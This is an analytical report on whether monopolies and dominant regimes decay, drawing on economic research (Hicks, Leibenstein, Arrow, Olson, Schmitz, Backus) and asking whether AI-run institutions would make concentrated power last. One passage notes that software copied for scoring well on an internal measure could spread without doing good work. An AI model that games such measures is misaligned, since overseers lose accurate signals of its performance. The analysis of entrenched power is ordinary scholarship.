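# Does concentrated control of a powerful technology decay through inefficiency and corruption?

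## What would it mean for concentrated control to decay?

Control of a technology or a territory is concentrated when one organisation holds it and no rival could soon replace that organisation. The holder may be a company with a patent that nobody can work around, a state monopoly, or a government that has beaten or absorbed its neighbours. Many people expect such control to decay because they think an organisation that nobody threatens grows wasteful and corrupt, and eventually becomes too weak to keep what it has.

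If a company or regime gains control and uses it badly, the harm will eventually end if dominance wears itself out, but it may be permanent if dominance lasts or some new technology stops the decay. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers group 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that a concentration of power based on advanced AI would probably be hard to reverse, partly because people whose labour no longer matters gain little by striking. The usual objection is that history has been in constant flux, so the effects of any one event fade. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) answers that past flux need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The essay argues that institutions run by AI could bring about lock-in, where some feature of society becomes very likely to persist for a very long time. The economist Robin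 Hanson is doubtful. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and software can outlive any person and still change their values.

Both sides here are making a claim about what happens to powerful organisations over time, and it is a vaguer claim than it looks.

### Level, trend and outcome

A dominant actor is a firm, state or other organisation that controls a technology or territory and has no rival able to displace it soon. People who say that monopolies or empires rot may mean that such an actor performs worse than competitors would in its place (a claim about level), that its performance gets worse over time (a claim about trend), or that this decline ends its control (a claim about outcome).

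Suppose one company has the sole right to run ferries across a river, and it spends $3 to carry each passenger when competing companies would spend $2. The level claim is then true, but the trend claim would be false if the cost stayed at $3 for a century. If the cost instead rose to $4 over thirty years, both claims would be true, yet the company would still have the only boats on the river, because the law keeps others off it and people have to cross. Control can also end without any decay. If somebody builds a bridge, the company loses its passengers even though its management is as good as ever.

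How long a declining actor can hold on depends heavily on its rent, which in economics means income above what it takes to keep a person or resource in its present use. If the fare is $6, and $2 is enough to keep boats and crew on the crossing, then $4 of every fare is rent. Waste takes $1 of that at the start, which leaves a cushion of $3 and brings total costs to $3. If costs rise 1% a year, they will take about seventy years to reach the $6 fare. At 3% a year, they will take a little under twenty-five. A steady decline can therefore go on for longer than most careers before it threatens the company.

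There is some evidence that trend and outcome come apart in real firms. Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, in which Hanson asks whether global governance would decay, as some kinds of system do, or keep improving, as others do, cites research finding that older firms grow more slowly but that the rate at which firms die does not seem to depend on their age. Hanson takes the slower growth as a sign of rot. If so, it is a rot that does not make old firms likelier to die than young ones. (It may not be rot at all. A firm that has filled its market will grow slowly however well its managers run it.)

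Concentrated control decays, in the strict sense, when a dominant actor gets worse over time at turning its resources into what it is trying to achieve. The standard is the actor's own aims, not anyone else's welfare. A secret police force that catches more dissidents per officer each year is therefore not decaying, and neither is a monopoly that charges more each year, if its owners want profit. A study showing that a monopoly wasted a third of its budget is evidence about the level of its efficiency, but doesn't show whether the waste was growing or would ever have led the monopoly to lose its position.

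### Inefficiency, corruption and the people in between

Inefficiency means getting less out of the available people and equipment than they could give, as when the ferry burns fuel while it sits at the dock. Corruption means using entrusted power for private gain, as when the purchasing manager buys the fuel from a cousin at double the price. The company may lose the same amount either way, but only the corruption makes someone richer.

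In *Active and passive waste in government spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) tried to measure corruption and inefficiency separately. Active waste benefits the official who makes the decision, and passive waste does not. In a 2008 draft, they gave bribery as an example of active waste and red tape as one of passive waste. They looked at what Italian public bodies paid for standardised goods, and used a policy experiment involving a national purchasing agency to tell the two kinds of waste apart. Some bodies paid systematically more than others for equivalent goods, and the differences were correlated with how the bodies were governed. They estimated that 83% of the waste was passive.

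On that estimate, replacing every self-serving official with an honest but otherwise identical one would have removed about a sixth of the waste. I would not apply the exact number elsewhere. It is a share, so it does not show how large the total was, and it comes from ordinary purchasing offices in one country, none of them dominant in the sense this report is concerned with. The standardised goods they bought probably also leave less room for kickbacks than a one-off construction contract. The estimate is still a useful correction to the assumption that when public money is wasted, someone must be pocketing it.

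Much of both kinds of waste comes from the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims when theirs differ and you cannot see all they do. The ferry's owner cannot watch everyone, so the ticket seller can keep some of the fares, and the captain can leave the engine running to avoid a walk below. The captain's case blurs the line between the two kinds a little, since an easier afternoon is a private gain. But some waste has nothing to do with differing aims. A captain who wants only to please the owner may still take a half-empty boat across at the wrong hour because nobody has worked out when people want to travel.

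### Why decline is easy to see where there is none

If we listed the most dominant companies and empires in history and checked each one fifty years after its height, nearly all would have declined. This would be true even if dominance did not harm performance, because people tend to call an actor dominant when it is at or near its peak, and whatever comes after a peak is lower.

Statisticians call the general effect regression to the mean. OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean*, a textbook chapter, explains it with a test that combines history questions with guesses about coin tosses. People with high scores tend to be above average in both knowledge and luck. When they take a second test, they know just as much history, but their luck does not carry over, so the best prediction of their new score is between their old score and the average.

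The size of the effect follows from one number. Measure each actor's performance by its distance from the average, in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely the actors spread around their average). If the spread stays the same and performance in successive periods has a correlation of *r*, the best straight-line forecast is

expected performance next period = *r* × performance now.

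If the correlation between performance in one period and the next is *r* = 0.5, an actor two standard deviations above average now has an expected performance of one standard deviation above average next time. It should lose half its lead even without any decay. Likewise, the worst performers should rise from two below average to one below. The same is true of the past, so an actor two above average now was, on average, one above in the period before. Anyone who picks out actors at their height will therefore find a rise before and a fall after, which looks like a life cycle even when the data contain none.

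In Overcoming Bias' *Civs Rot*, Hanson accepts that choosing a rare, impressive period can explain why the time before it looks worse, but he denies that it can explain the fall afterwards. He infers that something real, which he labels culture, must have gone bad. But if luck helped to make the peak, there was probably less of it both before and after, so selection would make both periods look worse. Hanson also observes that growth declines first, while a civilisation is still rich and unified, and that wealth and scale follow later. Wealth accumulates from growth, though, so it will lag behind growth whatever caused the downturn, including a run of bad luck.

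Horace Secrist, a professor at Northwestern University, made this mistake throughout his 1933 book, *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*. More than 200 charts and tables showed the most profitable firms falling towards the average over time and the least profitable rising towards it. The statistician Harold Hotelling reviewed the book, and later explained that he had meant to warn readers against concluding that firms tend to become mediocre. He wrote that a casual reader could take two theses from such a book, one "interesting but false and the other true but trivial".

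We can tell them apart by looking at the spread across all firms. If firms were converging on mediocrity, the spread would have shrunk, but it barely changed. With a correlation of 0.5, each firm on average keeps half its distance from the middle, which by itself would cut the variance (the square of the standard deviation) to a quarter. New luck adds back the other three quarters. Different firms are now at the top, but they are as far from the middle as the previous top firms were.

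In some real data the pull toward the average is stronger than in the 0.5 example. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, measured how well a country's economic growth in one decade predicts its growth in the next, and found correlations between 0.24 and 0.36. They put the historical average at 2% a year per person. With their coefficient of roughly 0.3, a country growing at 6%, two standard deviations above that average, has an expected growth rate of about 3.2% in the next decade. For firms, Hirsch (2018), in *Successful in the Long Run*, pooled 36 studies of abnormal profits, meaning profits above or below the norm, and found moderate persistence and signs of publication bias. But profit is an awkward measure here, because a badly run firm can keep earning plenty if its market is protected.

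Regression towards a fixed level of skill happens only once. The top scorer on one test falls back on the second, but has no reason to do worse still on the third or the tenth. A decline that continues period after period needs another cause. The country data show such a decline. The correlation between growth in the 1960s and later growth falls from 0.34 for the 1970s to 0.28 for the 1980s and 0.15 for the 1990s. Fixed national advantages would have kept those correlations level, so the advantages must have been fading. But the disadvantages of the slow growers were fading too, so the decline is not evidence that success corrupts.

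A serious objection is that success in business or war gives an advantage in the next contest, whereas scoring well on a test doesn't help with the next one. Profits pay for research and factories, and conquered provinces pay taxes and supply soldiers. Success therefore raises the level around which later luck varies. Suppose the actor at two standard deviations above average would otherwise be expected to fall to one in the next period. If it turns its gains into an advantage worth one standard deviation, its expected performance stays at two, and a fall to one would need an explanation. Even a country whose growth slows from 6% to 3.2% is still pulling away from the average country, which grows at 2%.

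Sutton (2007), in *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*, offers some support for the reply. He studied how long the leading firms in 45 Japanese industries kept their position over 23 years, and compared this with a benchmark model in which a firm's future depends on its current position and not on how it got there. In at least some industries, leaders lasted longer than the benchmark implied. The evidence is modest, since it comes from only some industries and 23 years is short compared with the lifetimes of empires, but it runs against the idea that the top position is itself a handicap.

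The same reply can be extended into an argument for decay. If success led to more success and nothing counteracted it, the first large states of Mesopotamia would have kept growing, and the world would have had a single government long ago. Something must limit growth, and it must affect large actors more than small ones. The cause could be internal decay, rivals who copy the leader's methods, neighbours who combine against the strongest state, or inventions that make an old advantage worthless. An actor that no rival can soon displace has much less to fear from copying and coalitions, so the turnover of past firms and empires is a guide to its future only to the extent that the turnover had internal causes.

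## Why would an actor without rivals grow inefficient?

Economists have proposed several causes of inefficiency that can arise without a rival. Nearly all would make a protected organisation perform worse than a competitive one, but only a few would make it get worse each year, and some of those stop having an effect after a while.

### The quiet life

John Hicks gave the best-known reason in a 1935 survey of monopoly theory, where he wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". A textbook monopolist picks the output that brings the most profit, but finding that output takes work, and the last bit of profit is rarely worth much. Suppose a company can sell Q units at a price of 20 − Q dollars, and each unit costs $10 to make. It does best by selling 5 units at $15, for a profit of $25. If it makes 4 units or 6, it still earns $24. A 20% error in output costs it only 4% of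 its profit, whereas a competitive firm whose costs rose 4% above the going price would lose money on every sale.

A monopolist that takes some of its gain as ease instead of money can keep doing so at the same rate, so this argument doesn't imply that it grows lazier every year. An owner who knowingly makes that trade isn't inefficient by their own standards, because ease is one of their aims. The trade becomes a loss when managers get the ease and the owners lose the money.

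Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, looked for that loss in American companies. Between 1985 and 1991, states passed 30 laws that made hostile takeovers harder. In a hostile takeover, someone buys a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them, so the laws gave lazy managers less to fear. Wages rose in the protected companies, especially for white-collar workers. The companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. The managers seem to have used their freedom more to avoid trouble than to expand their companies.

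In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Giroud and Mueller report that operating performance fell by 1.5 percentage points in the most concentrated fifth of industries, and hardly at all in highly competitive ones. Input costs, wages and overheads rose only where competition was weak. Managers apparently made less effort when they didn't have to worry about hostile takeovers or competitors. This is good evidence that performance drops to a lower level, but weak evidence that it keeps falling. The fall in plant openings and closures might make performance decline for a while, because a company that replaces fewer plants will have older ones each year until their average age levels off.

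### Slack, and the argument over its name

Economists who measured the harm from monopoly in the 1950s mostly assumed that monopolists kept their costs as low as anyone could, so they counted only the harm from high prices leading people to buy too little. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, pointed out how small that harm is. Suppose monopolies make half of everything, charge 20% too much, and lose 1.5% of their sales for each 1% they add to the price. The loss is half the price gap times the fall in sales, or ½ × 20% × 30% = 3% of what those industries produce, which is 1.5% of what the whole economy produces. He thought even these assumptions exaggerated the problem. Most of the published estimates he collected for monopolies and tariffs in actual countries were below 0.2%.

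Leibenstein argued that a larger loss comes from X-inefficiency, which means producing less than the available people and equipment could, because nobody is pressed to do better. Employment contracts don't spell out how hard people must work, nobody fully knows the best way to run a given plant, and firms can't simply buy some of what they need, such as good management. The same inputs can therefore produce very different outputs. He cited two oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For years, one had produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other. The less productive refinery began to improve quickly under new managers, with the same workforce. Advisers from the International Labour Organization, who reorganised factories in seven countries, often cut unit costs by more than 25% without adding capital.

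These cases suggest that organisations can achieve far less than they could, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the shortfall a lack of rivals would explain. They include Indian textile mills and Thai saucepan makers, which presumably had competitors, and Leibenstein conceded that nobody had shown the cases to be representative.

Slack can return quickly. When the advisers revisited some of the Indian and Pakistani plants after a year or more, managers had gone back to the old methods. In Leibenstein's model, however, costs eventually stop rising. Each firm decides how hard to try based on the industry's average cost in the previous period. Suppose each firm's cost is $1 plus half of last year's average. If the average starts at $1.50, it rises to $1.75, then to about $1.88, and levels off at $2. If it starts at $3, it falls towards the same $2. Suppose pressure then weakens and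 the $1 becomes $1.50. Costs will climb from $2 towards $3 and stop there. Someone who watched only the first few years would think costs would never stop rising.

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, objected in 1976 that Leibenstein had named a gap without explaining it. People who work less hard than they could are presumably choosing leisure, which also has value. A farmer who gets less than another from the same land may know less, and knowledge is an input like any other. That leaves error, and Stigler held that waste "will not become a useful concept until we have a theory of error". Koskela, Ballard and Bølviken (2023) quote this remark in *Waste* to attack it, and reply that much waste enters after the decision, when people try to carry it out in a factory where machines and materials vary.

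Neither Leibenstein nor Stigler settled the dispute with data. Leibenstein relied on other people's case studies. Stigler offered no evidence against X-inefficiency, according to an earlier historian of the dispute, and Frantz agreed in a letter defending Leibenstein. Freedman (2002), in *The xistence of definitional economics*, judged that the two were largely talking at cross purposes.

Stigler's complaint still matters for the question of decay, because we need to know what causes a gap to tell whether it will grow. If the cause is a taste for leisure, the gap should stay roughly constant. If it is missing knowledge, the gap may shrink as people learn. Leibenstein mentions a steel plant at Horndal in Sweden where output per hour rose 2% a year with no new investment. If the cause is a struggle among insiders over who gets the rent, the gap could widen as each group adds rules to protect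 its share. Schmitz (2012) argues in *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs* that such struggles were the cause in several American industries.

### What an invention is worth to a monopolist

A monopolist can also fall behind even when everyone there works hard. Kenneth Arrow showed why in 1962. For the company with demand of P = 20 − Q, an invention that cut unit cost from $10 to $6 would be worth $24, because the company would then sell 7 units at $13 and its profit would rise from $25 to $49.

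A newcomer with sole use of the same invention would gain more from it in a market where competing firms all have costs of $10 per unit and charge $10. The newcomer would like to charge $13, but its customers would go to those firms, so it charges just under $10, sells 10 units and makes about $4 on each, or $40 in all. If the invention costs $30 to develop, the newcomer will develop it and the monopolist will not. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profit replaces $25 that it was already earning, while the newcomer has no existing profit to replace.

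Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the monopolist may not be able to carry on as before. Suppose a rival will get the invention if the monopolist does not. The rival would then charge just under $10, and the monopolist, whose costs would still be $10, would earn nothing. The monopolist would earn $49 if it got the invention first, so it would pay up to $49 for it. The rival would pay at most $40, because it would have to keep its price below the monopolist's cost, whereas a monopolist that owned both methods could charge $13.

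Real cases will often fall somewhere in between. If *p* is the chance that a rival gets the invention when the monopolist passes it up, the monopolist can expect to keep 25 × (1 − *p*) by doing nothing, and the invention is worth

49 − 25 × (1 − *p*) = 24 + 25*p*.

The innovation is worth $24 to the incumbent if there is no threat of entry, as in Arrow, and $49 if entry is certain, as in Gilbert and Newbery. Its value to the incumbent exceeds the newcomer's $40 when the probability of entry, *p*, is above 64%. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the market, because a market ten times as large would make every profit ten times as large.

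This helps explain why some very large companies spend heavily on research. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Creative Destruction*, a chapter of his 1942 book, that the most important competition comes from new products, technologies and kinds of organisation, which threaten a firm's existence as well as its margins. A company facing such threats may behave as though *p* were high even if it has few competitors today. For a dominant actor, though, *p* is close to zero, and Arrow's sum applies as long as that remains true.

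The replacement effect slows improvement but doesn't reverse it. A monopolist that ignored every invention would keep producing at $10 a unit. It would fall further behind what competitors might have achieved, but it would not be decaying, and by its own standards it would not be making a mistake.

The effect also depends on wanting profit. Suppose a government ran the same industry, sold at cost, and cared only about the benefit to buyers, measured as what they would be willing to pay minus what they do pay. That benefit is $50 when the unit cost is $10 and $98 when it is $6, so the invention is worth $48 to the government, twice what it was worth to the monopolist and more than it was worth to the newcomer. A ruler who wants as many ships or vaccines as possible has no reason not to use a cheaper way of making them.

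### Losses that somebody else covers

Parts of a large organisation can also be protected from the consequences of their own losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who studied state-owned firms in socialist economies, introduced the term "soft budget constraint" for the expectation that someone else, usually the state, will cover a firm's losses. Managers who expect a rescue have little reason to cut costs. They gain more by lobbying the ministry for subsidies, tax relief or cheap credit, and by demanding more materials and workers than they need.

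The ministry could refuse, but refusing often costs more than a rescue. Suppose it has spent $10 million on a factory that turns out to need another $4 million and will be worth $6 million when finished. Nobody should have started it, since the total cost is $14 million. But the first $10 million is gone either way, so spending $4 million to get $6 million leaves the ministry $2 million better off than walking away. Managers who foresee this have good reason to understate the cost at the start. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin formalized this argument in 1995 and showed that concentrating credit in a single large lender can make the problem worse, because small lenders may be unable to pay for a rescue, which makes their refusal believable.

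A soft budget constraint lowers performance immediately and can also make it decline over time, because failing units never close. If 5% of a government's working factories became obsolete each year and it neither closed nor repaired any, 40% would be obsolete after ten years. This would happen even if every new manager were as able as the last. A dominant actor has nobody above it to cover its losses, but it can use its rent to rescue many of its own failing units.

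### Interest groups and long periods of peace

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Mancur Olson linked a society's inefficiency to how long it has been stable. When a lobby wins a favour for its trade, everyone in the trade benefits, including those who paid no dues. People therefore have little reason to join, and lobbies are hard to start. A few still form each decade, through luck or good leadership, and they seldom disband, so a society accumulates more of them the longer it remains stable.

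Each group has a reason to seek rules that cost the country far more than the group gains. Suppose its members earn 1% of the country's income and therefore bear about 1% of any general loss. If a rule wins them $1 million and costs the country $50 million, their share of the loss is about $500,000, so they still gain about $500,000. The group would have no reason to stop until the country's loss reached about 100 times the group's winnings. As such rules accumulate, they slow the movement of workers and money into new industries, and growth falls.

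Olson's main examples were West Germany and Japan, which grew quickly after 1945, and Britain, which did not. Dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed many of the older interest groups in West Germany and Japan, while Britain had kept its unions and trade associations. The comparison is weak evidence on its own, because countries that had lost so much of their industry would probably have grown quickly for a while as they rebuilt, whatever had happened to their lobbies.

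His reasoning also counts against the idea that monopolies of power decay, because it implies that a ruler has better incentives than a narrow lobby. A group with a third of the country's income would stop pursuing gains for itself when the country's loss reached three times those gains, while a ruler who owned everything would bear the whole loss from every bad rule. But the ruler still has to deal with the groups underneath, whose incentives have not improved and who have had a long time to organise.

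### Orders that lose their meaning on the way down

Even a ruler who faces no lobbies and wants no waste has to get orders carried out. In 1967 Oliver Williamson modeled how orders lose their intent as they pass down a tall hierarchy. If a fraction *r* of the intent survives each handover, *rⁿ* survives *n* of them. At 90% per handover, 53% reaches the bottom after six. Reports on the results go back up through the same people, and if they lose as much, only 28% survives the round trip.

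Some of the loss comes from subordinates who bend orders to suit themselves, but honest people garble messages too. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people reproduce a drawing of an owl in turn, each from memory of the previous person's version, and by the eighteenth version the owl had become a cat.

The model explains why performance is low in large organisations. It implies that performance will fall over time only if the hierarchy keeps adding layers, or if the people in it get worse at passing things on. Layers also accumulate slowly, since six handovers are enough to reach a million people if every manager has ten subordinates. One more layer would give the organisation ten times as many people at the bottom and nine times as much useful work from them, so its total output would rise greatly even though each person contributed less.

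Small improvements in each handover matter a good deal. If each one preserved 99% of the intent, 94% would survive six handovers. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way, so a head office that inspects the work at the bottom can preserve more of its intent than the formula gives.

### Success as a cause of decline

In January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to work out what is right in the old idea of decadence, and proposed two disadvantages that grow with success. First, a more successful actor gives up more when it explores alternatives. Second, as an organisation grows, contests inside it come to matter more to its members than contests with outsiders.

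Suppose a team at a successful company earns $1 million a week from existing customers, and a team at a start-up earns $10,000. Either could instead spend the week on an experiment with a 1% chance of bringing in $5 million. The experiment is worth $50,000 on average, so only the start-up should try it. Each decision not to experiment is sensible for the successful company, but after enough of them it has learned nothing new. Its shareholders may not mind, because they can invest its profits in the start-up, but a state without rivals has no comparable alternative to invest in.

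This argument has a gap, because the successful company could hire a second team for what the start-up pays its own and run the experiment too. The argument holds only if the company is short of something money can't easily multiply, such as the attention of the few people who can approve a new direction. Conditions must also change. Someone playing slot machines with fixed odds should try many at first and then stick to the best, and loses nothing by doing so unless the odds shift. So this mechanism produces a downward trend when conditions change and no trend when they are stable. When there is no rival to take up what the dominant actor has missed, the loss may just be an improvement that nobody makes.

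In Millidge's account of internal contests, managers in a small firm have good reason to care about the firm because their titles are worthless if it fails. In a large, safe firm, a manager's next promotion depends more on colleagues than on customers. A Roman emperor could lose a distant province to the Goths with little effect on himself, but a popular general might march on Rome and kill him, so he had good reason to weaken his own army. Supervision also gets harder as an organisation grows. People who serve themselves start to do better than people who serve the organisation, and over time they fill more of its posts.

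Whether this ends in collapse depends on timing. Millidge compares the self-servers to predators, which are scarce while their prey multiplies and then increase until both populations crash. If self-serving lags behind growth, an organisation could likewise grow well past the size it can sustain once self-serving spreads, then shrink suddenly. If it keeps pace, the organisation instead settles at a size where the productive members can just support the rest.

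The spread of self-serving behavior among members is the clearest reason, of the mechanisms here, to expect an actor without rivals to decline, because no outside contest remains to keep its members together. It is also among the least tested mechanisms. Millidge calls the essay speculative and gives no figures for how fast the behavior spreads.

Millidge also thinks one historical cause of decline has already disappeared. Steppe herders learned to ride and shoot while making a living, and settled states could not afford to train enough people to match them. Once states could pay for standing armies that trained full time, the herders lost their advantage. If a change in organisation could remove that cause, the other causes may not be permanent either.

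### Which of these causes need human staff?

If a dominant actor replaced all its employees with machines that did exactly what it wanted, the replacement effect would not change. The $24 and the $40 depend on demand and costs, not on how hard employees work. As long as something at the top was scarce, such as a ruler's attention or computing power, exploring would also still take it away from other uses.

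Machines of this kind would not prefer rest to work, so a staff made up of them would not seek the quiet life, though the owner still could. The X-inefficiency that comes from withheld effort would also disappear. The X-inefficiency that comes from not knowing the best method would remain until someone ordered a search for that method, and an actor under no pressure might not bother.

Obedience would only partly cure the loss of control in hierarchies. It would stop subordinates from bending orders for their own benefit, but they could still distort orders by accident, as Bartlett's volunteers did when they turned the owl into a cat without meaning to. This can happen in any chain where each link passes on a shortened version of what it received, whether or not the links are people. Fewer or more accurate handovers would reduce these errors.

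Soft budget constraints do most of their harm when a unit wants its project more than the centre does, because the unit then has a reason to understate the cost. If it reported the full $14 million at the start, the centre would reject the bad factory. Units would still sometimes underestimate costs by mistake, but finishing the factory would then be the right choice.

Interest groups of the kind Olson describes can still form when every government official is a machine. Farmers, regions and veterans can all lobby such a government, and they will have some influence for as long as the ruler needs their work, taxes or consent.

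The internal contests Millidge describes can arise only if members can do well while the organisation does badly. Human employees usually can, and software might too, even without any wish to get ahead. If a controller kept and copied the programs that scored best on some internal measure, programs that were good at scoring would spread whether or not they were good at the work.

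## How much did protected monopolies waste?

For several decades, most economists thought protected monopolies wasted almost nothing. Arnold Harberger's 1954 article *Monopoly and Resource Allocation* estimated that monopoly cost the United States at most a thirteenth of 1% of its national income, or about $1.40 per person a year. Harberger said he was amazed at how small the figure was.

### What Harberger's figure left out

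Harberger worked from the profits of 73 manufacturing industries between 1924 and 1928. He assumed that an industry earning more than the average return on its capital was charging too much and making too little, and that buyers would cut their purchases by about 1% for each 1% added to the price. If an industry's excess profit is a fraction *r* of its sales, the harm is then

½ × *r*² × sales.

An industry that sells $100 million of goods and makes $20 million of excess profit does $2 million of harm. The $20 million doesn't count as harm because it only moves from buyers to owners. The total stays small because harm rises with the square of excess profit, so an industry with the same sales but half the excess profit does a quarter of the harm.

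His estimate was small even though he chose most of his assumptions to make the loss look large. However, Kamerschen's Michigan State University thesis, *An Estimation of the "Welfare Losses" from Monopoly in the American Economy*, put the loss from misallocation at about 6% of national income, nearly eighty times his estimate.

The more important problem is that Harberger took each firm's costs as given, so he missed the waste inside firms that Leibenstein pointed to. Suppose managers in the $100 million industry spend $15 million of the excess profit each year on idle machines and unneeded staff. The recorded excess profit falls to $5 million, and the formula now gives a harm of $125,000, which is 94% lower than before even though the industry wastes $15 million more a year. To measure this kind of waste, we need a way to find out what a monopoly's costs could have been.

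### Three industries that lost their protection

One way to estimate the waste is to look at industries that suddenly faced competition. If their costs fell a lot within a few years and little else changed, they had probably been wasting about as much as they then saved.

*What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz 2005) studies the iron mines around the Great Lakes. For nearly a century they had been the only suppliers to the region's steelworks, because bringing ore in from elsewhere cost too much. The several mines put little pressure on each other because they all dealt with the same union and paid local taxes on each ton. A newcomer would have had to dig in the same places on the same terms. When one steel company opened a new Minnesota mine in the late 1970s, it had essentially the same union contract as the others.

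Steel production then collapsed in the United States and Europe, and Brazilian mines that had lost European sales began offering ore in Chicago. Schmitz cites an estimate that Brazilian ore would have cost over 20% less than local ore, though in his 2012 essay he says the Brazilians offered it at half the local price. Mine owners mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's mines and temporarily closed the rest while they considered shutting them permanently. Output per hour in the American iron ore industry, which had changed little during the 1970s, doubled between 1980 and 1987.

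Closing the worst mines never accounted for more than 7% of the gain in Minnesota, while improvements within the mines that stayed open accounted for at least 73%. New investment was at a record low, and Canadian figures show that workers' skills hardly rose. Mining technology did not advance worldwide either, since productivity barely rose in Brazil and Australia, where the industries were under little pressure.

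The rules about who could do which job changed. Before the crisis, machine operators could not tighten their machines' bolts, change the fuses, or even help the repair worker who came to do it. Repair workers were divided into close to 30 job classifications, and a welder had to wait for a pipefitter to do a pipefitter's task, even if the welder could do it. Meanwhile, the furnaces kept burning fuel at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit, because a short shutdown saved nothing. At Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, repair staff had worked over half of all hours. Managers there estimated that they needed two fewer repair workers for every five operators who looked after their own machines, and the repair staff's share of hours fell to about 28%.

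A determined owner can apparently remove this sort of waste without pressure from a competitor. In July 1986 the new owners of Robe River, an Australian iron mine, abolished its restrictive rules after replacing the senior managers. The industry was not in crisis. The union and the regional government resisted, and the mine shut for short periods. In the next five years production rose by about 75% and output per hour tripled. Still, no other Australian mine tried to do the same for many years.

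American cement followed much the same course as iron ore. By the 1970s its union had won strict work rules and wages as high as those of car workers. In the 1980s foreign producers offered cement on the West Coast and the Gulf of Mexico at half the American price. The union dissolved, the rules loosened, and Schmitz reports that labour productivity also doubled within a few years. *Competition at Work*, by Schmitz and Holmes, describes a related pattern in American shipping, where monopolies used inefficient technologies and competition from railroads reduced the problem.

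The sugar industry wasted resources in a different way. From 1934 to 1974, federal law let American sugar makers run a cartel. Each firm had a quota of sugar to sell, each established farmer had a quota of acres to plant with beets, and neither could sell their quotas. Low-productivity factories therefore kept making too much sugar and high-productivity ones too little, which would have been wasteful even if every factory had been run as well as possible.

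### Rules that divide the rent and destroy part of it

Schmitz offers the same theory for all three industries. Protection creates rent, and owners, managers, workers and sometimes towns compete for it. Each group wants a share that the others can't take away. If only pipefitters may touch pipes, managers can't threaten to give their work to welders. If a farmer has an acreage quota, the sugar factory can't move away and buy its beets from somebody else. Such rules secure each group's share but shrink the total rent.

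The workers may have liked having less to do, which would make some of the apparent waste a job benefit. Stigler would probably have made this argument. Schmitz replies that it might explain idle workers but not idle machines, which wasted fuel and equipment without benefiting anyone.

Schmitz leaves open why the groups didn't drop the rules and share the savings, but suggests that they may have been unable to agree on how to divide the money, or to trust each other's promises. Say a mine earns $100 million of rent a year under rigid rules, and the workers get $50 million of it. Without the rules, the mine would earn $130 million. The owners could offer the workers $65 million to give up the rules, but the workers would then lose their bargaining power, and the owners might pay them only $40 million the next year. The workers therefore refuse, and $30 million a year is lost. If competition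 from foreign ore is about to close the mine, refusing would leave the workers with nothing, so they accept.

Distrust in this industry was well founded. Before building Minnesota's iron ore pellet plants, investors insisted on a state constitutional amendment limiting taxes on pellets, because they expected the towns to impose heavy taxes once the money was spent. Decades later, many steel companies were trying to escape pension promises they had made to workers who retired early in the 1980s.

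On this theory, the waste depends on both the lack of rivals and how many insiders can hold up the work. A dominant actor whose staff could not hold up the work would avoid the waste.

Schmitz put the labour wasted under the work rules at 16 to 17% of value added, which is what an industry's output is worth beyond the materials it buys. Wasted energy and capital brought the total to a little over 20%. He put the loss in sugar at 20 to 30%, but called it a share of profits in one place and of value added in another, which could be very different amounts. For a national estimate, he assumed that work rules caused the same proportional loss in every industry known for strong unions and rigid rules, such as construction, airlines and steel. Those industries produced just over a quarter of GDP in 1977, so the loss comes to about 5% of GDP, more than sixty times Harberger's estimate.

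Schmitz calls this calculation "extremely crude". His estimate is probably also too high, because he extrapolated from industries whose costs fell dramatically when their protection ended, and these were likely more wasteful than most. The 20% figure better describes how much a badly run protected industry can waste for years while staying in business than how much protected industries typically waste.

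### Better plants, or fewer bad ones?

Testing whether competition usually makes organisations better takes more than a few dramatic cases. Backus (2020), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, compared hundreds of local markets for ready-mix concrete in 1982, 1987 and 1992. Concrete starts to harden in the truck, so plants compete mainly with their neighbours, and some areas have many more plants than others. Backus measured output in cubic yards rather than revenue, which would have made plants that charged monopoly prices look productive.

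Concrete plants in crowded markets produced more from the same inputs. Competition might have made individual plants more productive, or it might have closed the unproductive ones and left only the good ones to measure. If competition only closes unproductive plants, a dominant organisation that beat its rivals by being more productive has no reason to get worse once those rivals are gone.

Backus used a model of how plants decide to close to separate improvement within plants from the closure of weak ones. A market one standard deviation more crowded than another produced about 4% more from the same inputs. About 3.4 percentage points of this came from improvement within plants and about 0.3 from closures, too little to distinguish from zero. The best plants also gained about as much from crowding as the worst, whereas closures alone would have raised mainly the bottom of the range. Plants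 in crowded markets specialised more in concrete and used more management hours per hour of production work, which fits the idea that managers in less crowded markets were slacker.

The evidence comes mostly from comparing different places. When Backus looked only at changes within the same plants over time, the estimate was similar but too imprecise to rule out no effect. The average market had more than 13 plants, so the 4% is the difference between more and less competition, and the gap between competition and monopoly could be much larger.

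The takeover laws that Bertrand and Mullainathan studied offer a different test, because they protected managers from being replaced without changing competition for customers. A firm comes under the takeover law of the state where it is incorporated, wherever its plants are. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law. Wages in the protected plants rose by about 4% for white-collar staff and 1% for production workers. Productivity fell slightly, by just over one place in a ranking of 100 plants in the same industry.

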